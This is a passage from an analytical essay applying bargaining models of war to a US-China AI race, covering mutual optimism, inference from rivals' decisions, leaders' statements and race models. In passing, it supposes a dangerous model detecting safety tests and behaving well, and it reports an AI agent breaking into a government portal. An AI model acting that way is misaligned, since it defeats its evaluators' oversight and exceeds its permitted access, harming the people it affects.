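Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may still be optimistic after a refusal. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and A assigns these probabilities of about 37%, 33% and 30%. Fighting costs each side 0.1. A's best opening demand is 0.85 of the prize, which only the weakest B would accept. If B refuses, A raises its estimate that B is the strongest type from 30% to 47%. But if A could then make just one more demand, it would ask for 0.6, which the strongest B would refuse, rather than the 0.35 that would guarantee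 peace.

If A is happy with the present division and has an unlimited right to call back, it has no reason to concede anything, because it can answer every threat by reopening talks with another useless proposal. B's threat has force only if A eventually loses the ability to stop the war by talking.

Slantchev and Tarar also think Fey and Ramsay rely too much on the comparison with trade. A trader with good private information wants to hide it, since otherwise nobody will take the other side of the deal. A strong country in a crisis usually wants its rival to know that it is strong, but a weak one has reason to pretend to be strong. A country's willingness to fight may therefore be a bluff, which makes it less clear evidence of what the country knows than a trader's willingness to trade.

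AI fits neither description neatly, because a country may want to advertise its progress or, like the trader, to conceal it. A rival has to work out which motive is stronger before it can learn much from what the country does.

The theorem also depends on the settlement terms being the same whichever side asks for talks. Slantchev and Tarar (2010) show in their *Online Appendix* to the same article that war can return if A gains even slightly from making B ask. Suppose this advantage is worth 0.02 to A, and A would lose 0.18 by fighting B instead of settling. A will then stand firm whenever it puts the chance that B will fight below 0.02/(0.18 + 0.02), or 10%, and will occasionally get a war it did not want.

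This is a gap in the theorem, though a small advantage creates only a small risk. If making B ask were worth 0.002, A would stand firm only when the chance of war was below about 1%. The advantage might be larger in AI negotiations, because a government that asks for a pause may appear to be losing, so each may prefer to wait for the other to ask.

### Conflict without mutual optimism

Slantchev and Tarar went further and claimed that, in the standard bargaining model, war occurs if and only if there is mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay rejected this, pointing out that Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic whenever it is confident enough to make the risky demand. Since war follows only from that demand, the claim is true by definition. This definition also has the odd consequence that, once A is willing to gamble, greater justified confidence makes war less likely. If the chance that B is weak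 rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of war falls from 40% to 10%.

In Slantchev and Tarar's model, only B has private information. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, show that the claim fails if A has even a little private information too. They then try several definitions of mutual optimism, including that both sides are strong, that their estimates of winning add up to more than one, and that no settlement would satisfy both. Mutual optimism is not both necessary and sufficient for war under any of these definitions. Depending on the definition, war can happen without mutual optimism, mutual optimism can exist without war, or both.

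War can happen without mutual optimism. Suppose that in the earlier example, where each side was equally likely to be strong or weak, A can now demand any share of the prize and B must accept or fight. With the same numbers, a strong B rejects every demand that A makes, even when A is weak. A weak A puts its chance of winning at 0.3 and a strong B puts its own at 0.7. The two sides fight even though these estimates add up to one, which means there is no mutual optimism.

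Another of Fey and Ramsay's examples suggests how loose the connection between mutual optimism and fighting can be. Each side's strength is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The strongest side would beat the weakest 75% of the time. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one in half of all possible pairings, but they are high enough to rule out a deal in only 2%. Fey and Ramsay's solution implies that the sides fight in about 75% of pairings. In a few others, the sides settle even though their estimates add up to slightly more than one.

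Fighting is this common because A's demand is also a signal. A strong A asks for more to show its strength, and a slightly weaker A is tempted to copy it. B cannot safely accept every high demand, because a weak A would exploit that. Whether a country fights depends on whether it is stronger than its rival might otherwise think, which can be true even when it expects to lose.

The results weaken Blainey's version of the private information argument more than the broader argument. Hidden strength still causes bargaining to fail in these models, but an observer could not predict the failure just by asking each government for its probability of winning and checking whether the two add up to more than one. The precise results also depend on modeling bargaining as a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, which is a crude picture of negotiations between the United States and China.

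### When one side can start a race

The conditions of the 2007 theorem fit AI poorly. The clearest mismatch is that either government can impose a race on the other without its consent. If China pauses while the United States continues, China falls behind without securing a settlement, because neither government can impose restraint on the other.

The other conditions are doubtful as well. A government that expects great benefits from AI and little danger may not regard a race as wasteful. A race has no recognisable beginning, so its start can hardly be common knowledge. Because nobody has built superintelligence before, two governments have little shared experience on which to base a common prior.

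Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, consider the case where either side can start a war alone, which changes the inference each side should draw. If the rival is going to fight anyway, a country's own choice makes no difference. Its choice matters only if the rival holds back, so it should consider what it would learn from that restraint.

In the earlier example with strong and weak sides, the peaceful outcome is an even split. Suppose that strong sides fight and weak ones do not. If A is strong, it reasons that its decision will matter only if B is weak, in which case A's chance of winning is 0.9.

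| How a strong A reasons | A's chance of winning | A's payoff from fighting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores what B's choice reveals | 0.7 | 0.65 | Fight |
| War needs both sides' consent, so B must be strong | 0.5 | 0.45 | Take the even split |
| Either side can start a war, so A's choice matters only if B is weak | 0.9 | 0.85 | Fight |

A weak A holds back, because fighting another weak side would give it a payoff of 0.45. War therefore breaks out whenever at least one side is strong, which is 75% of the time. Both sides are optimistic in only a third of those wars. With the same beliefs and costs, there were no wars when war needed consent.

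Even two pessimistic sides can end up fighting. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, each country has a one in three chance of having a hidden weakness. A strong country, meaning one without the weakness, beats a weak one 65% of the time, and all other contests are even. If winning is worth 1 and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, a strong country expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from fighting a random opponent, so it would prefer an even split. But if it thinks that only weak rivals hold back, it expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from attacking a rival that does. Strong countries therefore fight, and war occurs in eight cases out of nine. There is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which nobody treats restraint as a sign of weakness and nobody attacks.

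Optimistic rivals may also keep the peace. In another example, a country may have a new offensive technology, an effective defence against it, or neither. Countries with the defence expect to do well in a war, mainly because they would do well against an attacker with the new technology. But such an attacker would start the war anyway. The defence gives no advantage against a rival that holds back, so two countries with the defence can both be optimistic and remain at peace.

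These examples suggest a danger for negotiated restraint. If Washington thinks China would pause only if it were behind, Chinese restraint will encourage Washington to press ahead. Beijing may draw the same conclusion from American restraint. Each side might then race even though neither was confident at the start. Real governments could try to avoid this by bargaining over the terms of a pause, which these examples do not allow.

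A rival's decision to race can still be bad news about a country's chance of winning, if a weaker rival would have stopped. In the example, a strong A that sees B start a fight should lower its estimate from 0.7 to 0.5. But if B would race whether it was strong or weak, A learns nothing about B's strength from its decision and can reasonably stay at 0.7. Both sides can then remain confident during the race. Their confidence would not explain the race, though, because they would have raced without it.

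### When a rival's race looks reassuring

The same decision means something different when the confidence is about controlling AI rather than winning. The 2007 proof relies on the fact that the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one, but nothing similar limits their estimates of danger. A country that learns its rival has found AI safe has some reason to feel safer itself.

Suppose both countries initially think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. B then runs a private test, which gives a warning with probability 0.8 if AI is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. A cannot see the result, but it can see whether B continues. On average, 100 such cases would give these results:

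| | Test gives a warning | Test is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| AI is safe | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Suppose B continues only when its test is clean. If A sees B continue, A can infer that this is one of the 62 clean cases. AI is dangerous in 6 of them, so A should lower its estimate of danger from 30% to about 10%. If A sees B stop, A should raise its estimate to 24/38, or about 63%.

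If B would race whatever the test showed, A learns nothing from seeing B continue and should stay at 30%. Now suppose B ignores half of its warnings. It would then continue in 18 dangerous cases and 63 safe ones, so A should lower its estimate only to 22%. What A can learn therefore depends on what B would have done after a warning, which A never sees if B continues.

This could rule out a deal. The earlier bargaining model assumed that each side put its chance of winning at 0.7 and that catastrophe was as far below losing as winning was above it. Under those assumptions, a deal required a shared risk of catastrophe of at least 12%. If each side takes the other's decision to race as evidence of a clean test, and both lower their estimates of that risk from 30% to 10%, a deal is no longer possible.

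Bad news about winning has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival's decision also lowers each side's estimate of its own chance from 0.7 to 0.6. Each then demands about 0.45 of the prize, so a deal is possible again, but there is much less room for one than at the original estimates of 0.7 and 30%, when each side would have accepted 0.19.

A government should usually be cautious about treating a rival's decision to race as evidence that racing is safe. In the RAND model, a country whose rival accelerates would continue after either a warning or a clean test. A country's decision to continue is therefore good evidence of safety only if stopping was a viable option.

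The two inferences also support opposite actions when a rival shows restraint. If B stops, A may conclude that B is weak and A can win, or that B has found a danger and A should stop too. A country that pauses because of a warning therefore needs its rival to understand why, or the rival may see the pause as an opportunity.

### How two sides can reassure each other wrongly

Suppose both countries run the test and both get a warning. Each would put the danger at 63% based on its own result alone. But both continue because they fear falling behind, and each assumes that the other would have stopped after a warning. Each therefore infers that the other's test was clean. A warning and a clean test cancel out here, so each returns to its original estimate of 30%. If they had compared results, the two independent warnings would have raised their estimates to 87%.

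Both sides have made the same error. Each knows that it continued despite a warning, but does not consider that its rival may have continued for the same reason. Officials could plausibly make this error, since a government sees the pressure on itself more clearly than the pressure on its rival.

A mistake can also spread when one country moves first. Suppose countries A and B each stop only if they put the danger above 40%. A gets a clean test and continues. B gets a warning, but it infers from A's decision that A's test was clean, so it puts the danger at 30% and continues too. If A then treats B's decision as evidence of a second clean test, its estimate falls from 10% to about 3%, although anyone who knew both results would put the danger at 30%. A has mistaken the effect of its own decision for independent evidence. Serena cites research showing that people who draw such naive inferences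 can follow one another into the wrong choice.

Clean tests can mislead even when both countries report them honestly. If the two tests fail independently, two clean results should lower the estimated risk from 30% to about 3%. But suppose both tests use the same method, and a dangerous model can detect the test and behave well. Both tests may then make the same error. If their results always match, the estimate should stay at 10%, the level after one clean result. That is nearly four times the estimate the two governments would reach if they treated the tests as independent.

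## What American and Chinese decision-makers believe about winning and control

The calculations so far have assigned each government a chance of winning and an estimate of the danger. Real leaders seldom give numbers, so evidence of their beliefs has to come from speeches, policy documents, official news reports and crisis exercises. Much of this evidence is what leaders chose to say where a rival could hear them.

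A change in American officials' vocabulary makes their statements harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The White House now lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities on web pages such as *ICYMI* (2026). SI there means AI in general, so the slogan does not commit the United States to building AI far beyond human ability, though a Chinese official might read it as such a commitment.

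The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI", CBS News reported. China's foreign ministry sounded less enthusiastic, saying only that it respected the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

### What Washington says about winning

Trump has said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," a remark Rendall and colleagues take from press coverage of September 2026. The forecast matters more for bargaining than the claim about the present. Taken literally, it implies that the American chance of winning is close to 1. If each side lost the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by racing, the United States would demand 0.9 of the prize, and a deal would be possible only if China put its own chance of winning at 0.2 or less.

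Few politicians mean their statements about winning the AI race as literal predictions. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is about how much the winner gains, and the title of the administration's 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, states a goal. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised that the United States would win the race when he presented a military AI strategy early in 2026, but people also make such promises when they face a stronger opponent, so this doesn't show that he expected to win.

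American policy suggests less certainty about winning. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought victory was assured. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. A government that expected to win whatever China did would gain little from such limits, so American confidence may depend on keeping the chips out of Chinese hands. That would make it risky to trade chips for restraint, because handing them over would lower America's chance of winning if the deal later collapsed.

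Officials within the administration also disagree with each other. The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) described a cabinet rift over China policy and a controversy over the chipmaker Nvidia on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls before this latest tightening, and they doubt that it has consistently acted like a government in a race. A model that assigns the United States a single estimate of 0.8 may be averaging the views of officials who would say 0.6 and others who would say 0.95. In that case, the terms Washington would accept depend on which officials prevail.

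### What Beijing says about the gap

Xi has spoken more modestly. In April 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had grown much stronger in AI overall but still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He urged officials to face up to the gap and redouble their efforts.

Xi's admission of a gap is better evidence than a remark at a summit, because he was addressing people whose work depended on an accurate picture. But he also wanted them to work harder, which gave him a reason to mention shortcomings as well as progress. Admitting a gap does not mean he expects China to lose, and even a country that expects to lose can demand more than its rival will offer. The more important question is whether Chinese leaders expect the gap to close, which depends partly on why it has narrowed so far.

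### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of 17 November 2026, describes how the practice has spread from academic experiments into industry, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

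The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, they can follow American developers closely but will struggle to overtake them, and the gap should widen once American companies block their access. If most of the progress comes from their own engineering, the gap should keep narrowing even without that access.

Suppose the United States would have a 0.9 chance of winning if Chinese progress depended on distillation and a 0.5 chance if it did not. Washington is 80% sure that it does, while Beijing thinks the chance is only 20%. Washington then puts its own chance of winning at 0.82, and Beijing puts China's at 0.42. These estimates add up to 1.24, so if racing leaves each side worse off by 0.1, no deal exists that both would prefer to racing. This could happen even if the two governments agreed exactly on how far apart their best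 models are today.

Published research can show that distillation happens, but it gives little indication of how much distillation contributes. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A project of that size transfers selected skills at low cost. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, which is close to the American forecast.

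Each side also has a reason to prefer its own explanation. If China caught up by copying, American chip controls may have worked as intended and need only a companion policy against distillation, whereas they look less useful if China caught up through good engineering despite them. People close to Chinese developers would naturally rather credit the engineers, especially after American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive distillation in September. In July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property.

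*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how prominent American developers also borrow from China by building products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Their choice suggests that these models are worth using, at least for the price, but it does not show where the models' abilities came from.

Cutting off access would test the American official's explanation, which would look weak if American companies blocked distillation and Chinese models still kept pace. But Washington is tightening chip controls at the same time, so if the gap widens, each side could credit a different cause and the disagreement might continue.

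### Could both countries win?

The American and Chinese governments may want different things from AI. In August 2025 China's State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan's targets are more than 70% uptake of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Chinese government documents in the Reuters investigation also encourage distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, though they do not tell companies to distil American models.

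American statements put more weight on having the most capable models, though Washington wants wide adoption too. A July 2025 article, mentioned in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, counts five separate AI "races" between the two countries.

If the two countries' goals really are separate, their estimated chances of success can add up to more than one without conflicting. Suppose the United States cares only about leading at the frontier and puts its chance at 0.8, while China cares only about adoption and puts its chance at 0.7. If success is worth 1 to each side and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, they expect 0.7 and 0.6. Now suppose that slowing frontier development avoids that loss and leaves both chances unchanged, but makes American success worth a fifth less. The United States would then expect 0.64 and China 0.7. The United States would need at least 0.06 in compensation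 to accept, and China could give up to 0.1 without being worse off, so a deal is possible even though both sides are confident.

The example also shows why Washington might distrust Chinese enthusiasm for such a deal. Nearly all of the sacrifice is American.

How far this applies depends on how much a lead at the frontier is worth. If AI that speeds up its own development could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, leading in factory robots would not make up for the other country's loss, and the two would again be competing for the same prize. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. In support, they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of such a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier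 cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

Their judgement covers only what China does "at any rate in public", and from outside, a secret programme would look much the same as no programme. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The absence of a visible race is some evidence against one, but an American official who already expects a race can attribute that absence to secrecy.

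### What Washington says about control

Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* headline of 14 September 2026 that reports Trump as saying a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI. This is perhaps the closest thing to an American statement of confidence in control. Trump seems to expect the technology to remain manageable, though reining in AI could just as easily mean dealing with companies, job losses or misuse as with systems that resist correction.

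Most other American statements concern regulation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen on 19 November that regulation could hamper innovation. Opposing rules does not require a low estimate of danger, since an official might think catastrophe quite likely and still reject global regulation because he thinks it would bind the United States more tightly than China, or would not work.

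Even a decision to race is weaker evidence of such beliefs than it seems. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. In the earlier bargaining example, two governments that were confident of winning and considered losing the race at least as bad as catastrophe would race even if both put the risk of losing control at 20%. An observer might wrongly conclude that both were confident of keeping control.

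Rendall and colleagues argue that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intended. They mention the dismissals of early 2025, which removed most federal employees working on AI, including on its safety. But those cuts targeted probationary staff across the government, so they are weak evidence of what anyone thought about AI. Silence about a risk is also hard to interpret. A government may say nothing because it thinks the risk is 1%, has never considered it, or does not want to alarm voters and investors.

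### What Beijing says about control

Chinese leaders speak about the danger more openly. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal in Washington two months earlier.

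Chinese state television has gone further. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), broadcast on 5 October, told viewers that the threat from AI is comparable to nuclear weapons in several respects and that some consider it harder to manage. It quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's argument that rivals can cooperate against this threat because no country wants AI to take over, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war.

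The programme was in Chinese and for a domestic audience, so American negotiators were probably not its main target. That makes it somewhat better evidence of real concern than a summit speech. But it illustrated the danger with American failures, and a broadcaster that wanted to make the United States look reckless would have chosen the same stories. In one, a chatbot used by US military intelligence misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and forces prepared to board the ship before an officer checked the report. In another, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal.

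Neither Xi's statements nor the programme shows how much Beijing would give up to reduce the danger. Giving up something valuable would be stronger evidence of fear than calling for coordination. China's rapid push for AI adoption suggests that worry has not slowed it much, but a government could want AI in every factory and still fear the most advanced systems.

### Four accounts of Shenzhen

The November meeting would have been a good opportunity for the two governments to agree on how to describe the problem. The public accounts of what they discussed differ considerably.

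A second Xinhua report, the Chinese-language *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by Yang and Wang (2026), includes a proposal by Trump to cooperate more on "super intelligence", which the English version leaves out. Treasury Secretary Bessent counted an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

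| Account | Human control of AI | Military decisions | Cooperation or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, in Chinese | Xi: AI must always stay under human control | Not mentioned | Trump: more cooperation on "super intelligence" |
| Xinhua, in English | The same | Not mentioned | Xi: closer coordination on safety |
| Bessent, 20 November | Not a general commitment | Humans should always take part | Leaders agreed on the military point |
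| Trump, to summit leaders | Not the subject | Not the subject | Opposes global regulation |

Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither Chinese report mentions the military understanding and that neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding builds on a commitment made in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

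Keeping an officer involved in decisions to attack is also different from keeping control of AI itself. A government could insist on an officer's involvement because it doesn't trust a chatbot to identify a ship's cargo, even if it is quite sure that no AI system will ever resist being switched off. The understanding is therefore weak evidence that the two leaders have similar estimates of the risk of losing control of AI.

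BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of the meeting, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish basic safeguards. It also reports Trump's remark that they discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition. Without one, they could have agreed about the dangers of superintelligence while one meant today's AI and the other meant something that does not yet exist.

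An earlier remark raises doubts about whether the leaders understood each other's positions. Before the Washington summit on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the White House that same day. Trump may have misjudged Xi's view, or known it and wanted to lower expectations. Chinese officials may also have been less keen on limits in private than Xi was in public. If Trump believed Xi wanted no limits, he would have seen little point in offering any, whatever he thought of the danger.

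### Researchers and company leaders

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 leading AI experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In the same survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

People might detect such a system and stop it, so the second figure is not a probability of catastrophe, and officials who accept the survey in full could still disagree about whether to race. Suppose a government accepted the even chance and thought one such outcome in four would end in disaster. Its estimate of the risk would be 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%, just above the 12% at which a deal became possible in the earlier example with two confident rivals. If it thought only one in ten would, its estimate would be 5%, and it would race.

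The survey is also three years old, and Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts of AGI's arrival have quickly moved earlier since then. The respondents were researchers, whose views matter here only if governments listen, and governments do not always accept experts' warnings. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

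Some company leaders sound more worried than the government that oversees them. When Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump played down the idea within days. Company leaders may know more than officials, but they do not all agree. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. An official who wanted to ignore Amodei's warning could cite that essay as justification.

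### Why complacency might prevent a war

Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers do not take superintelligence seriously, and so are neither confident of controlling it nor afraid of losing control. Policymakers have no concrete evidence of such a system and no experience with one, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They may therefore underrate the danger of AI escaping control. But their disbelief may also make preventive war less likely, since a government will hardly attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop something it considers a fantasy.

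To illustrate the second effect, suppose an attack would certainly stop A's programme but would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, while B would lose 0.8 if A gained a decisive strategic advantage. B expects to gain from attacking only if it puts the chance of A gaining that advantage above 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. A complacent government that puts the chance at 5% would not attack. If new evidence raised its estimate to 50%, it would have a reason to.

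Convincing governments that superintelligence would be powerful could therefore be dangerous if they still expected to control it. They would see a larger prize and a more threatening rival, which would give them more reason both to race and to attack. A government that also feared losing control would have more to gain from a deal, though it might want to stop the rival's programme by force if no deal was available.

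Other writers worry more about how uncertainty affects governments that already take AGI seriously. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of their rivals' abilities and intentions and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Complacency offers some protection against these dangers, but a single dramatic advance could end it in one capital before the other.

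Rendall and colleagues also describe how governments and companies could become complacent later, if developers appeared to have made AGI safe. They see a precedent in nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will work for ever.

### What people recommend in a simulated crisis

RAND has tested how such beliefs affect decisions in an exercise where participants advised the American president during an imaginary crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Participants first received intelligence that China had launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for government support.

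Participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China tended to recommend speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The bargaining model would predict this split, since what matters in it is how bad catastrophe is compared with losing the race.

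Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response and more seriously considered options that could destabilise relations with China. Others disagreed about how much time remained, partly because they defined AGI differently.

The pattern does not prove that beliefs caused the recommendations. Someone who has long distrusted China may find the danger of falling behind more vivid and the danger from AI less so. Participants also risked nothing by being wrong, and the exercise put them only on the American side, so it does not show how Chinese officials would respond to news of an American crash programme. That question is probably more pressing, given how openly the US government says it intends to win.

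The participants had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim to have reached AGI. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such a breakthrough would give its owner a lasting lead. Without that ability, the president's advisers had to rely on beliefs they already held.

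## What more information does to an AI race

In several models of AI races, developers who know more about each other take more risks, even though the kind of knowledge that participants in RAND's exercise wanted ought to make restraint easier. Confidence in winning blocks a deal only while the rivals disagree about who is likely to win.

The effect of more information on an AI race depends on whether rivals learn which of them is ahead or how likely the race is to end in catastrophe for them all. Most of the formal work varies what rivals know about their relative strength and assumes that they already agree about the shared danger.

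### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains an early model of this kind. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

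A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. This was close to reality at the time, they thought, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

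| What the teams know | Risk if e = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

In the middle column, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety by 0.01 would raise that chance by 0.005, but it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to be careless.

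A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. With these numbers it sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 2 is completely safe and one with 0.5 has a 75% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The stronger team always wins, so the danger is greatest when both are weak.

When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and sets its safety at 0.5. The other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and it prefers a 30% chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, until it reaches 0.2. At that point the other team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to zero, which makes disaster certain. A lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

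Two strong teams can easily be close in capability, so publicity is especially harmful when skill matters most. If μ rises to 10 and e stays at 1, the risk is about 1% when teams know only their own capability and 10% when they know each other's. But with less enmity, publicity can reduce the risk, as the last column of the table shows.

These results cover only information about the teams' relative strength. Every team already knows exactly how safety affects the chance of disaster, so the model cannot show whether agreeing about the danger would help. The teams also cannot bargain. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), teams can sign a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes if they win.

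Suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, so its AI has a 30% chance of success. The leader's expected payoff is 0.3 and the other team's is zero. Now suppose a pledge binds the winner to donate half its profits, and both teams value each donated dollar as much as 80 cents of their own profit. Losing is now less bad, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.54. Its expected payoff rises to about 0.49 and the other team's to about 0.22, so both gain from the pledge.

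A leader that knows it is ahead by 1 or more would refuse, since it is already completely safe and would give up a tenth of its payoff without gaining anything. But Bova and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities often widens the range of pledges that firms would sign. Information that makes an unregulated race more dangerous may therefore also make a deal easier to reach.

### When luck matters

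In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, with a parameter m that measures how decisive a lead is. If one country's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 60% at m = 2, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

When countries learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. In one of the examples, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If luck plays a large part, a country gains little by cutting corners, even in a close race.

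An AI race could be very decisive if AI speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. A reliable public ranking of American and Chinese progress would be most dangerous in that case, provided the two countries were nearly level and had no deal.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information might have prevented that build-up. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 revealed a close rival,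 and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

The examples fit the model, but they are weak tests of it. The United States sped up both times it thought it was behind, once wrongly and once rightly, so the examples may show only that governments become alarmed when they think they are behind. The number of missiles a country builds is also poor evidence of how carefully it builds them.

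The effect of a large gap between rivals may depend on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country is not very capable, the trailing country waits to use a risky technology until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

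### Seeing a rival stop

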